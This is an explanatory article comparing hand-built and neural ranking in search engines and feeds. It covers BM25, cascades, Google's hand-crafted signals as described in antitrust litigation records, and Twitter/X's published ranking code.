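# Hand-built and neural ranking systems: predictability, debugging and the cost of opacity

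## How a search engine or feed orders its results

Ranking is the step in which a search engine or social feed orders items before showing them to a person. A search engine ranks web pages against a typed query. A feed ranks posts, videos or products, using the person's past clicks, follows and viewing in place of a query. In both cases, software gives each item a score and sorts by it. Engineers can write the scoring rules themselves, or they can train a neural network on examples of good and bad results to produce the scores. Large systems often combine the two. The choice affects the quality of the results and how well engineers can predict, repair and change the system once people depend on it. A design that produces good results may still be hard to predict, repair or change.

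A signal is a number that the system computes for an item, or for a query and an item together, and uses to help decide the item's rank. Examples are the number of links pointing to a page and the number of times the query's words occur in it. A signal is hand-built if engineers chose its formula, curve and thresholds and can read them, even if they fitted some of its constants to data. An end-to-end neural model is a single trained network that turns raw inputs into ranking predictions with no hand-built signals in between. In a mixed design, neural models supply some of the scores, and readable rules combine or limit them.

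### From trillions of pages to ten

One of the fullest public accounts of a large ranking system comes from the US government's antitrust suit against Google. Pandu Nayak, a vice-president of search at Google, testified for the company in October 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023) records his description of how Google narrows the web's trillions of pages to the few it shows. Google keeps only hundreds of billions of pages in its index, partly because so much of the rest is spam. A typical query might match millions of those. The system retrieves tens of thousands, uses scoring that takes little computation to reduce them to several hundred, ranks those with its best scoring functions, and shows about ten.

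A search engine's index is like the one at the back of a book, except that every word has an entry, which lists the pages containing it. Engineers call this an inverted index and each list a postings list. For the query "turkey recipe", the software reads the lists for "turkey" and "recipe" and keeps the pages that are on both. Many lists are too long to read in full in a fraction of a second. Google therefore sorts them so that the likely good pages come early, as Nayak explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023), and the software stops once it has enough pages.

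The next stage cuts tens of thousands of documents to a few hundred, so it has to use little computation per document. It relies on signals such as how well the words match, how pages link to one another, where the user is, and which results earlier users clicked. The models that need more computation run only on the documents that remain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts the final neural stage of a production search engine at roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds for 50 documents. At that rate, running the same model over 30,000 documents would take between 6 and 30 seconds, unless the operator added many more machines.

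Researchers call this arrangement a cascade. In *Optimizing Compound Retrieval Systems*, Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2025) describe it as a sequence of models, each of which re-ranks only the top results of the one before, so that the model that needs the most computation handles the fewest documents. If the first stage misses a page, no later model can bring it back, a limit that *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes as a recall ceiling. A search engine with a strong neural network in its final stage can therefore still fail because a word-matching formula in an earlier stage missed the relevant page.

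Platforms that serve advertisements and recommended items work in much the same way. *Retrieval-as-a-Service* (2026) describes inverted indexes on these platforms as early "hard filters" that run before more computationally demanding models. The number of stages can vary. *One-Step Retrieval Framework for Real-Time Sponsored Search Ads Using Hierarchical Text Representations* (2026) presents an advertising system that skips the usual relevance check and preliminary ranking and passes retrieved ads straight to the final ranker.

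The results a search engine shows depend on rules as well as scores. Google's public guide to its ranking systems lists a rule that generally allows no more than two listings from one site among the top results, and another that shows only the most relevant of several near-identical pages. These rules depend on which other results are present, so a score computed for one page at a time could not express them. The guide also describes demotions, for example of sites that receive many valid copyright removal requests.

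### BM25

The best-known cheap signal is BM25, a formula for how well the words of a document match the words of a query. Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others developed it, and its full name, Okapi BM25, preserves the name of the search system at City University in London that first used it. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, give it in the usual form. Each query word t that occurs in the document contributes

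IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

and the document's score is the sum of these contributions. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, and A is the average length in the collection. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is:

IDF(t) = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 10,000 of them gets a weight of about 2 (with logs to base 10), while a word found in 100 gets about 4.

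The fraction makes each repetition of a word count for less than the one before. In a document of average length, with k₁ set to 1.2, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two occurrences by about 1.4, ten by about 2, and a hundred by about 2.2, which is nearly the maximum. A spammer who repeats a word a hundred times therefore gains little over one who repeats it ten times. The fraction also corrects for length, since long documents contain more of every word. With b at 0.75, a single occurrence in a document of twice the average length counts for 0.7 instead of 1. Setting k₁ to 0 would ignore repetition, and setting b to 0 would ignore length.

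*Okapi BM25*, a page in a Cambridge University Press textbook, suggests the customary values of 1.2 to 2 for k₁ and 0.75 for b, but recommends tuning both on a set of test queries, by hand or with an automatic search. It also notes that under the version of IDF given above, a word that occurs in more than half the documents gets a negative weight, so a document loses points for containing it. Anyone who studies the formula can find this problem before running it, and can easily fix it by setting the minimum weight to zero.

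As long as a word's weight is positive, BM25 is monotonic in that word's count, so raising the count can only raise the score if all else stays equal. Its weakness is that it ignores word order and meaning. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same score, and a page that says only "automobiles" scores zero for the query "cars". BM25 is still in use despite this, and *Latent Terms* (2026) describes it as surprisingly competitive with modern neural methods, especially when its constants are tuned for each dataset.

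### Rankers that learn from examples

Tuning can change k₁ and b, but not the shape of the BM25 formula. Learning to rank allows the formula itself to vary. Xu and colleagues explain that engineers describe each pair of query and document by a list of signals, or "features", such as the length of the query, the number of links to the page, the BM25 score, and the distance between the query's words in the text. Each pair also has a relevance label, often from a human judge. A training procedure then searches for the function of the signals that best reproduces the labels. The function can be trained to predict each label separately (the pointwise approach), to predict which of two documents is more relevant (pairwise), or to put a whole list in the right order (listwise).

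Decision trees are a common choice for the function. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the signals, such as whether the page has more than 50 links and, if so, whether the query occurs in its title. Every path through the questions ends in a number. A single small tree is easy to follow, but practical rankers such as LambdaMART (2010) add up the outputs of many trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

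A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. A network may have millions or billions of weights, and an engineer cannot normally say what any one of them is for.

A network works on numbers, so it represents each word, query or document as a list of numbers called an embedding. Text with similar meanings has embeddings that lie close together. Nayak gave the example in court of "porpoise" and "dolphin" landing near each other and "Paris" landing far away, in a space of perhaps 128 or 256 dimensions. Embeddings let a search for "cars" find a page about automobiles.

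Early embeddings gave each word one fixed position. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, computes a position that depends on the surrounding words. In "the animal didn't cross the road because it was tired", the word "it" is placed close to "animal", but changing "tired" to "too wide" moves it close to "road". BERT, a transformer model from 2018, brought these context-dependent positions into search. Today's large language models are also transformers.

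Engineers use transformers for ranking in two main ways. A bi-encoder computes separate embeddings for the query and the document, then compares them. The system can prepare the document embeddings in advance, which makes the method fast enough for the early stages of ranking. A cross-encoder takes the query and document together, so it can compare every word of one with every word of the other, but it has to run again for each pair. Engineers can also prompt a large language model with two documents and ask which is more relevant, which takes even more computation. This gives better rankings than scoring documents individually, but comparing every ordered pair among 1,000 documents takes 999,000 calls to the model. Oosterhuis and colleagues trained a system to choose which comparisons were worth adding to a BM25 ranking, and it came close to the quality of the full set with a fraction of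 the calls.

### Chosen, fitted and readable

Who chose a ranker's formula, whether anyone fitted its constants to data, and whether a person can read the result are three separate questions. A hand-built ranker can therefore use machine learning to set its constants, and a person may be able to understand a learned ranker.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a set of litigation notes, explains what Google's engineers mean by "hand crafting" a signal. They look at the data, choose a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) or some other function, and work out where its threshold should lie. In the extreme case they pick the midpoint by hand, but for most signals they run a regression, a standard statistical method for fitting constants. So even when engineers choose the shape of the curve, a hand-built signal usually contains numbers that came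 from data.

A training procedure can produce a decision tree with only four questions, which anyone can read even though no person chose them. The same procedure can produce a thousand trees, which nobody can follow as a whole, although each tree is still easy to read. A file of ranking rules that has grown for fifteen years may be just as hard to follow, even though people wrote every line. Engineers choose a large neural network's architecture, training data and measure of error, but training on that data determines everything else, and reading the weights explains very little. Readability therefore seems to depend more on a system's size and structure than on whether a person or an algorithm wrote it. Much of the argument for hand-built ranking is an argument for readability, while neural ranking is favored largely because it can fit very flexible functions to a lot of data, and a system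 can have some of both advantages.

### A toy scorer

A small invented ranker makes these differences easier to see. It has three raw signals. Anchors is the number of links to the page whose text matches the query, body is the number of times the query's words occur on the page, and clicks is the number of times earlier searchers chose the page for that query. With logs to base 10,

score = 3 log(anchors) + log(body) + log(clicks)

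| Page | Anchors | Body | Clicks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 10 | 10 | 3 × 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 |
| Q | 10 | 100 | 100 | 3 × 1 + 2 + 2 = 7 |

The weights are made up, but the shape is realistic. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google's top-level signals are linear combinations of the logs of raw signals, built so that their effect on ranking is monotonic. The logs mean that each tenfold increase is worth the same, so going from 10 links to 100 earns as much as going from 100 to 1,000. (Zero has no logarithm, so a working version would add 1 to each count.)

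Page P outscores page Q by one point. It is three points ahead on anchors and one point behind on each of body and clicks. If the weight on anchors were w instead of 3, P would score 2w + 2 and Q would score w + 4, so P would rank higher whenever w is greater than 2.

### What engineers want besides good results

A narrow change alters only the results it was meant to alter. Suppose automated clicking has inflated the counts of some pages, and engineers respond by capping log(clicks) at 3. Every page with 1,000 clicks or fewer keeps its score, and only pages above the cap can fall. If the engineers instead cut the weight on anchors from 3 to 1.5 because one query was returning a bad page, P's score drops to 5 and Q's to 5.5, so the two change places. Pages may also change places on any number of queries that nobody had complained about. A readable formula lets engineers work out in advance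 which pages can move, even when a change is not narrow.

Debuggability is how easily engineers can trace a bad result to its cause and fix that cause. If P turns out to be a spam page, engineers can find by subtraction that its whole advantage comes from links, and then inspect those links. A system may allow tracing without repair, or repair without tracing. In a mixed design, engineers might see from a log of scores that a neural component put P on top, but still have no particular constant to correct.

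Foreseeing a ranker's failures means working out which kinds of query or page it will handle badly before users run into the problem. In the toy scorer, multiplying a page's links by ten raises its score as much as multiplying its clicks by a thousand. A person who notices this can predict that website owners will buy links. Such foresight is always partial, because the formula doesn't show how many owners will do so or which odd queries people will type.

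The last property is how well the work divides among many engineers. A large search engine has hundreds of signals and many teams, and each team needs to improve its own part without undoing another's work. Adding the signals together makes this easier, because one team can clean up the anchor counts while another works on clicks. But the teams' work is not fully separate, because all the signals share one scale. If the first team's new method halves every page's count, each page loses about 0.9 points and the order stays the same. If it halves the counts of only some pages, those pages fall relative to the others, and the old weights may no longer suit the new counts.

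### How people judge a ranker

In a live experiment, a company shows some users the old ranking and others the new one, and compares how the two groups behave. In a variant that Nayak described to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, each user gets a single list that interleaves results from both versions, and the clicks indicate which version contributed the better ones.

Clicks can be misleading because people click on sensational headlines and then regret it. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that when Google makes small improvements to the quality of the pages it shows, live experiments tend to come out slightly worse. Google therefore relies mainly on human raters, about 16,000 at the time, who grade results for a sample of queries against published guidelines.

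The standard research measure for combining grades like these into one number is nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). In its simplest form, it divides each result's relevance grade by log₂(rank + 1), adds these up, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. If only one page is relevant, a ranker scores 1 for putting it first, 0.5 for putting it third and 0.33 for putting it seventh. Researchers then average the scores over all the test queries. This average can rise while many individual queries get worse, and finding out which ones requires checking each query's score.

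## The case for hand-built signals

An average score can hide a query whose results got worse, and someone still has to find the cause and fix it. The main argument for hand-built signals is that they make this work possible. Google is the best-documented holder of this view. In two calls in early 2025, Pandu Nayak and Hyung-Jin Kim, the engineer who started Google's page quality team, explained the company's ranking to James Allan, a professor who was Google's expert witness on information retrieval in the antitrust case. The U.S. Department of Justice published notes of the calls as court exhibits. The notes are partly redacted summaries and give no weights or curves.

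According to Kim, Google's engineers hand-craft almost every signal apart from RankBrain and DeepRank, two neural models, so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". They want to understand fully how a signal works so that they can find its faults and improve it.

### How engineers make a signal

Engineers choose a curve for each signal and usually fit its constants by regression, using data such as the content and structure of pages, users' clicks, and grades from human raters. An invented example shows what this involves. Suppose they want to turn the time a searcher spends on a page before going back to the results into a number between 0 and 1. They might use the sigmoid

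s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the time in seconds, m is the midpoint, at which the signal equals 0.5, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. With m at 30 and k at 0.1, a visit of 10 seconds gives 0.12, a visit of 50 seconds gives 0.88, and anything over a minute and a half gives almost exactly 1.

A regression would choose the m and k that best reproduce the raters' grades for a sample of pages. An engineer who distrusts the result can overrule it. For example, people who look up the temperature may leave a good page after five seconds, but this curve gives such a visit only 0.08. If the engineer sets a midpoint of 3 seconds for weather queries, the same visit gets 0.55, and all other queries keep the old curve. Kim described similar adjustments. Google can change how a signal responds to unusual cases, such as after criticism in the press, though the edges are hard to place.

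The toy scorer's three signals come from what Kim called the ABC signals: anchors, body and clicks. Google's click signal, like the one in the example above, records how long users stayed on a page before they returned to the results. Together the three produce a score, called topicality, for a document's relevance to the query. Engineers combined them "in a relatively hand-crafted way", and kept changing the combination until about five years before the call.

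Page quality is a separate score that depends mostly on the site and changes little from one query to the next. One of its inputs is PageRank, Google's original measure of links, which Kim described as a page's distance from a known good source. Another signal, Navboost, counts how often users clicked each document for each query over the past 13 months. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which decided what Google must do to restore competition, quotes the engineer Eric Lehman describing Navboost as "just a giant table". An engineer can look up any entry in such a table and see where the number came from.

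Google uses more than 100 raw signals and combines them in stages. The judge compared each top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid, with layers of simpler signals underneath. Kim said that engineers fit curves at every level. To repair a bad quality score at the top, an engineer still has to work down through these layers to the input that caused it.

### Why a sum of logarithms is easy to take apart

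The toy scorer adds up weighted logs, as Google's top-level signals do. A sum of logs is the log of a product, so the toy formula could also be written

score = log(anchors³ × body × clicks)

Doubling a page's links multiplies this product by eight and adds about 0.9 to the score, whether the page has ten clicks or ten thousand. The gap between two pages' scores is therefore the sum of the gaps on the separate signals. If the formula also contained log(anchors) multiplied by log(clicks), the effect of doubling the links would depend on the number of clicks, and there would be no single correct way to divide a page's lead between links and clicks.

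Monotonic effects also make it easier to find the cause of a ranking error. If more links can only help a page, an engineer investigating a page that ranks too high can look for signals that are too high and rule out too few links as the cause. But a page that repeats a word 500 times is more likely to be spam than one that repeats it five times, and a body signal that can only rise with the count cannot reflect that. Engineers have to add another signal to catch such pages, and Google keeps a separate spam score.

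### Tracing a bad result

According to notes from the U.S. Department of Justice, Nayak typed "james allan umass" into Google during the January call and opened an internal debugging window. The window first showed that the software had expanded "umass" to "University of Massachusetts", recognized "James" as a first name, and allowed for the spelling "Allen". Below that, a table listed the ten results with each one's score on every top-level signal and its total. Nayak could also select any two results and compare them signal by signal.

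The two parts of the window help to separate two kinds of fault. If the software had misunderstood "umass", it would have ranked the wrong pages highly even with perfect signals, and adjusting a signal would have been the wrong repair. If it had understood the query, the engineer could move on to the scores. For pages P and Q in the toy example, the comparison looks like this:

| Signal | P | Q | P's lead |
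|---|---|---|---|
| 3 log(anchors) | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| log(body) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| log(clicks) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | +1 |

P beats Q only on anchors. Suppose the engineers check P's links and find that the owner bought them. They could cap log(anchors) at 1.5, the value for about 32 links. P's links would then add 4.5 points instead of 6, its total would drop to 6.5, and Q would overtake it. Every page with 31 links or fewer would keep its score.

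The engineers can work out both this and the harm to other pages before they change any code. An honest page with 10,000 links would lose 7.5 points and get no more credit for its links than a page with 32. The comparison does not determine the exact cap, because any cap below about 1.67 would have put P behind Q. To choose among these caps, the engineers would have to test the change on many other queries.

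Engineers might do better to keep the curve and change which links they count. If 90 of P's 100 links came from sites with the same owner, and engineers decided to ignore such links, P would have 10 links left and a score of 5. Honest pages would lose only the links of this kind that they had. Engineers can see from the comparison screen that they should look at the links, but not which repair to choose.

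### Repairs at Google

One of several repairs Nayak described to Allan involved an early signal that compared how often users saw a link with how often they clicked it. People tend to click the top result, so the signal favored pages that already ranked first. For the query "currency conversion", the first result might be reasonable but no better than the second. It would still get more clicks because of its position, and those clicks would keep it first. A Google engineer changed the calculation to account for a link's position.

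The published notes don't explain the new calculation, but a simple version would divide a page's click rate by the usual rate for its position. Suppose 30% of searchers usually click the first result and 15% click the second. If the page in first place gets 30% and the page in second place gets 20%, the page in first place scores higher on the original signal. The corrected values are 1 and 1.33, so the page in second place now scores higher.

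This repair supports the case for hand-built signals fairly well. The signal was a ratio with a plain meaning, and someone who thought about it could see that it mixed a page's appeal with its position on the screen. A neural model trained on the same clicks would learn the same bias. Its engineers could correct the training data in much the same way, so the repair doesn't require a hand-built signal, but having one gives engineers a separate number in which to notice the problem.

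Another case began with public criticism over reports that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur" was from a Holocaust denier. Google changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first. Nayak used the case to explain why engineers have to handle variety among results carefully. A mixture of results is helpful for a search like "Michael Jordan", which may refer to any of several people, but not for a question about whether the Holocaust happened.

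The Holocaust query shows why a search company may need to repair a particular result quickly, even if its results are excellent on average. It is weaker evidence that hand-built signals made the repair possible. Nayak's account leaves out which signal Google changed, how long the change took, and which other queries it affected. A rule applied after ranking could also have moved the page, whatever kind of model had ranked it.

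Kim mentioned the related problem of deciding when to show a box offering help to people who search about suicide. Google put a great deal of work into the curves and thresholds for it. Showing the box to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but failing to show it to someone who does could be disastrous. An explicit threshold lets engineers decide how many needless appearances to accept for each failure avoided, and explain that decision to people outside the team.

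Separate signals are also easier to retire. Nayak said that Google drops a signal when a better one replaces it, when it performs poorly, or when changes in the web make it less useful.

### The reasons Google has given since 2008

Google's preference for hand-built ranking is much older than the 2025 calls. *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008), a blog post, quotes the entrepreneur Anand Rajaraman on what Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, had told him. Google then ranked pages with a formula that combined about 200 signals. This seemed to Rajaraman like an ideal problem for machine learning, because Google had a manageable number of signals and huge amounts of training data from users and raters.

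By Google's own measures, its best learned ranking model was as good as its hand-tuned formula and sometimes better. According to KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008), the company ran the model in parallel but did not fully trust it, and kept using the formula for the results people saw.

Norvig suggested two reasons. One was the hubris of the experts who wrote the formula, who believed they could beat a learned model. The other was the search team's worry that a learned model would be more prone than the hand-made formula to catastrophic errors on searches very different from the training data.

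The second reason holds even when the learned model scores well. Suppose a new ranker raises nDCG by 0.01 on 999 of every thousand queries and lowers it by 0.8 on the other one. The average still rises by about 0.009, even though one search in a thousand now fails badly. If the test set contains none of the strange queries, the failures won't appear in the results at all.

Rajaraman reports the team's belief but no test of it. The learned models he had in mind in 2008 were also very different from today's. They ranged from simple regression to support vector machines, which learn a boundary between good and bad examples, and had nothing like a modern language model's training on text. Google has since added neural models to its live ranking, despite its earlier fear about unfamiliar queries.

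Amit Singhal ran Google search for much of this period. MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's Head Of Search Leaves & Its Machine Learning* recounts that he joined the company in 2000 and rewrote its founders' original ranking algorithm. When he announced his departure in February 2016, The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* reported that he had approved RankBrain but hesitated to use machine learning more widely because he worried that it might be unpredictable and that people could not see how it worked. John Giannandrea, who had led Google's work on machine learning, replaced him.

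An anonymous Hacker News commenter, gregw134 (2024), who claimed to have been a Google search engineer from 2019 to 2023, gave a more detailed account. The commenter recalled a "semi-famous internal document" in which Singhal argued, against the other leaders of search, that Google should use less machine learning, or at least contain it, so that engineers could still understand and debug the ranking. In the commenter's impression, complexity "exploded" after Singhal left, as every team launched deep learning projects. This is second-hand evidence about Singhal, who had left three years before the commenter arrived, but it is consistent with the newspaper report.

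Google's representatives continued to give the same reason in public after Singhal left. At a conference in March 2017, Gary Illyes of Google said he did not expect machine learning to take over most of the ranking algorithms, because it was too hard to debug. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017) reports that he had also said this in October 2016. In December 2020, John Mueller, also of Google, wrote more mildly that some algorithms were more suitable for machine learning than others, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not All Google Search Algorithms Are Suitable For Machine Learning* (2020).

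More recently, Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, explained why the company couldn't apply machine learning to all of search at once. Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight On Black Box AI Models In Search* quotes him as saying that complex models can act like "a kind of a black box", which makes them hard to debug when the systems around them change or when engineers need to replace them. He added that the retrieval and ranking underneath Google's AI-written summaries were still "the old school".

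In 2008 the worry was how a learned model would behave on strange queries. By 2017 it was what engineers could do once they had found a bad result. Solving one of these problems need not solve the other. A model might handle strange queries very well and still leave engineers with no obvious way to correct its few mistakes.

None of these people argued that hand-built formulas gave better results on average, and Norvig said the learned model had already caught up. Google argued that it was worth giving up some measured quality, if necessary, for a system that engineers could repair.

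### The comparison with Bing

Kim went further, saying that Google's approach had given it a big advantage over Bing, Microsoft's search engine. He said Microsoft builds very complex systems and uses machine learning to optimize their functions. Its engineers find it hard to know where a fault lies and how to fix it, and deep learning has made this worse. Google, by contrast, had managed to respond to the many challenges it faced, he said.

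The two companies differed in how much they relied on machine learning. At a conference in January 2019, two Bing employees, Frédéric Dubut and Nagu Rangan, estimated that machine learning made up more than 90% of their core ranking algorithm. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* (2019), they were guessing in answer to a question during a panel discussion. It is also unclear what the percentage measured. It could describe a system in which machine learning sets the weights on a hundred readable signals, or one in which a single network does everything.

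Kim's description of Microsoft comes from a competitor, and he gave no figures for how long either company takes to repair a bad result. Google also had advantages over Bing unrelated to readable code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google's agreements to be the default search engine on phones and browsers had illegally helped it gather far more user data than its rivals. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of clicks and queries, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as many. The court also partly credited Google's lead to RankEmbed, a neural model that helps with rare queries. Kim may be right that Google could fix problems faster, but the gap in quality isn't evidence for it, because Bing could have been just as easy to debug and still have produced worse results.

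### Code that works for reasons nobody knows

Engineers do not necessarily understand why the signals they build by hand work. Kevin Lacker, who worked on Google's search algorithms from 2005 to 2009, gives an example in Search Engine Roundtable's *The Google Search Algorithm Is A Lot Of Trial & Error Coding?* (2019). He was struggling to make a signal useful, and Singhal suggested taking its square root. Lacker objected that nothing in the problem involved squaring. Singhal drew a curve that rises and then flattens, and said that anything with that shape would do, including a logarithm, and that Lacker could multiply by 2 or add 5 if it helped. The advice was to "just make things work and we can make it make sense later".

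The advice in Lacker's story came from the man who later became known for resisting systems that engineers couldn't understand. A Google speaker describes the same way of working in a transcript that Search Engine Roundtable published. According to the speaker, engineers traditionally set the weights on factors such as redirects and internal links by making up numbers, seeing whether they work, and adjusting them if they don't.

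A partial answer to this objection is that anyone can calculate what Lacker's square root does, even though it had no theory behind it. A spammer who increases a page's links from 100 to a million raises a square-root signal from 10 to 1,000, but a base-10 logarithm only from 2 to 6. An engineer can therefore see that the square root is more vulnerable to link spam without knowing why one formula did better than the other on the test queries. Engineers can more reliably work out how a hand-built signal will behave than explain why it was chosen.

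Someone still has to check a hand-built formula to find its errors. The same anonymous commenter reported finding an off-by-one error deep in a formula from an old launch. It had been reordering the top results for 15% of queries since 2015, and when the commenter left Google in 2023, it was unclear whether anyone had fixed it. The commenter told this story to show that newer, more complex systems contain hidden bugs, but readable code should make an arithmetic error in a formula easy to find. If the account is accurate, this one survived for years at a company that valued readable code.

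Such oversights are more likely in larger systems. HuffPost's *Do Search Engine Algorithms Get More Complicated Over Time?* offers the rule of thumb that a simple, intuitive rule is easier to understand and maintain than a machine-learned system. This applies to simple cases, but repairs tend to complicate a system. A cap on links, a special midpoint for weather queries and an allowance for screen position are each easy to explain. After several hundred such changes, a new engineer may understand every line of code and still be unable to explain a page's rank.

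In ML@Scale's *One deleted model with one over-trusted agent*, Francesco Lorenzo, a senior engineer on Google's page quality team, describes a similar problem in large-scale machine learning. "It's never a clean architecture," he says. Temporary patches pile up and become problems that nobody has scheduled time to fix. His remark suggests that replacing hand-written rules with models does not by itself stop patches from accumulating.

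### Evidence from a lawsuit

The notes of the two calls also need some care as evidence, because they come from Google's side of a legal dispute. Google's in-house counsel joined the call with Kim, and lawyers from Williams and Connolly joined both. In a later filing, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) and the states suing alongside it identify the Kim notes as Allan's back-up notes. Google was then trying to avoid an order to share search data with competitors, and it argued that they could use the data to reconstruct its ranking.

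The description of signals as hand-built fits that argument closely. A curve may take engineers years to get right, but someone with enough examples of queries, results and clicks could estimate its shape. Kim made this point repeatedly. He said an earlier leak of internal documents had revealed the names of some ranking components without their curves and thresholds, but that someone could probably work those out from the data too. He made the same claim about the suicide help box. Google therefore had reason to stress both how much work its signals had taken and how easily others could copy them.

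The government's lawyers disputed the second part, pointing out that Allan himself had testified that reproducing Google's whole search system would be "a long slog" and had compared a copy trained on its data to a parrot mimicking a human. The judge called Google's worry about mimicry overstated and ordered it to share some of its click and query data. But he refused to make Google hand over its quality and popularity signals, partly because the quality signal came mostly from sources other than user data. Both sides have appealed and, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google is also fighting a European order to share search histories, arguing that this would expose private information.

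Google's interest in the case is a good reason to doubt Kim's claims about how much effort the signals took and how far they put Google ahead of Bing. But it is a poor explanation for Google's preference for hand-built signals, because the government filed its suit in October 2020, twelve years after Norvig's account and more than three years after Illyes's remarks about debugging. The judge also cited Kim's notes on matters of fact, such as PageRank's role in the quality score.

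Kim's statement that almost every signal is hand-crafted is harder to interpret because it counts signals without measuring their influence. One neural signal with a large weight could affect more results than fifty hand-built signals with small weights. The court listed signals from deep learning among Google's top-level signals. The quality score may be changing too, since Lorenzo's team now owns a model that estimates how good a page is and feeds its score directly into ranking. Nayak told Allan that Google was rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", with large language models taking a more prominent role. He mentioned the computing time they would need as one consideration.

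## The case for end-to-end neural ranking

By 2008, a learned model had caught up with Google's hand-tuned formula while still relying on signals that engineers had designed. Supporters of end-to-end neural ranking expect a network that works from raw inputs to do better. It can find patterns that nobody thought to compute, and it can keep improving as a company gives it more data and computing power. It also leaves engineers with fewer programs to maintain, because it doesn't need many of the ones that compute signals. The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a good test of this argument because it published code for its ranking system both before and after it moved to such a design.

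### What a simple sum leaves out

Suppose a feed scored each post by adding a number that describes the viewer to a number that describes the post. The viewer's number would be the same for every post, so everyone would see the posts in the same order. To rank chess posts higher for chess players, the formula needs a term that depends on the viewer and the post together, which statisticians call an interaction.

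Engineers can write some interactions by hand, such as the number of times a viewer has liked an author's posts. But a hundred signals form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the useful ones may be hard to guess. Someone might enjoy long posts about chess, but only in the evening and only from accounts that their friends follow. A neural network can represent a combination like this without anyone specifying it, and training strengthens the combinations that help it predict what people do. It can also learn that "porpoise" and "dolphin" are related, which engineers would otherwise have to list by hand.

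This flexibility is also why more data helps. A few thousand examples may be enough to settle the five constants in a formula, and the next billion will barely change them, but a network with a billion weights has much more to learn. *RankNet*, a history of Microsoft's learned rankers, reports that a faster training method let the company's ranking team use much larger data sets, which improved accuracy. That model was a collection of decision trees, so the benefit of more data is not specific to neural networks.

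### Twitter's ranker in 2023

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023. Its main ranker, called the heavy ranker, was already a neural network, but it relied on about 6,000 engineered features, according to tianpan.co's *Going Viral on Twitter by Reverse-Engineering The Algorithm*. X's documentation for the older system lists some of the programs that supplied them. Real-graph estimated how likely one user was to interact with another. Tweepcred used PageRank to measure users' reputation. SimClusters grouped users into communities, and another service counted how many of the accounts a viewer followed had liked a given author's posts.

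From these inputs, the heavy ranker predicted how likely the viewer was to take each of several actions, such as liking a post or replying to it. Twitter multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a visit to the author's profile and 13.5 for a reply. Social Media Today gives 75 for a reply that the author then engages with. These are revised figures. A reply was originally worth 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's social media research center, so Twitter halved the value of a reply soon after publishing it.

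Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, considered the formula the most important part of Twitter's release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, he wrote that no major platform had published such a formula before. He added that the weights weren't in the code because Twitter changed them so often that it stored them separately.

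Engineers therefore designed the input features for the 2023 ranker's neural network and chose how to weight its predictions.

### How X ranked posts in 2026

The system that X published in January 2026 removed most of the input engineering. It first collects a few thousand candidate posts. One program, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. Another, Phoenix, uses a bi-encoder to search posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow and find those with embeddings that best match the viewer's. X then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts.

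Phoenix also contains the ranker, a transformer that takes in the viewer's history as a sequence of events. According to code reproduced by the documentation site Mintlify, each event includes the post, its author, the actions the viewer took (such as liking the post), and the part of the app where it happened (such as the home page). Nobody has to compute how often the viewer likes that author's posts, because the network can infer something similar from the sequence.

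The network looks up the embeddings for posts and authors in tables. X has too many posts to give each its own row, so it uses several hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn an ID into a row number. Two posts may share a row under one function but are unlikely to share rows under all of them. In a table with a million rows, the chance that two posts share rows under two independent functions is one in a trillion.

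X adapted the transformer from Grok-1, a language model that its sister company xAI had released. The ranker's inputs in this part of the code are IDs, actions and places in the app rather than the text of posts, so it seems to learn about a post mainly from how people respond to it and its author. A separate service, Grox, handles tasks that require looking at the content, such as detecting spam and sorting posts into categories.

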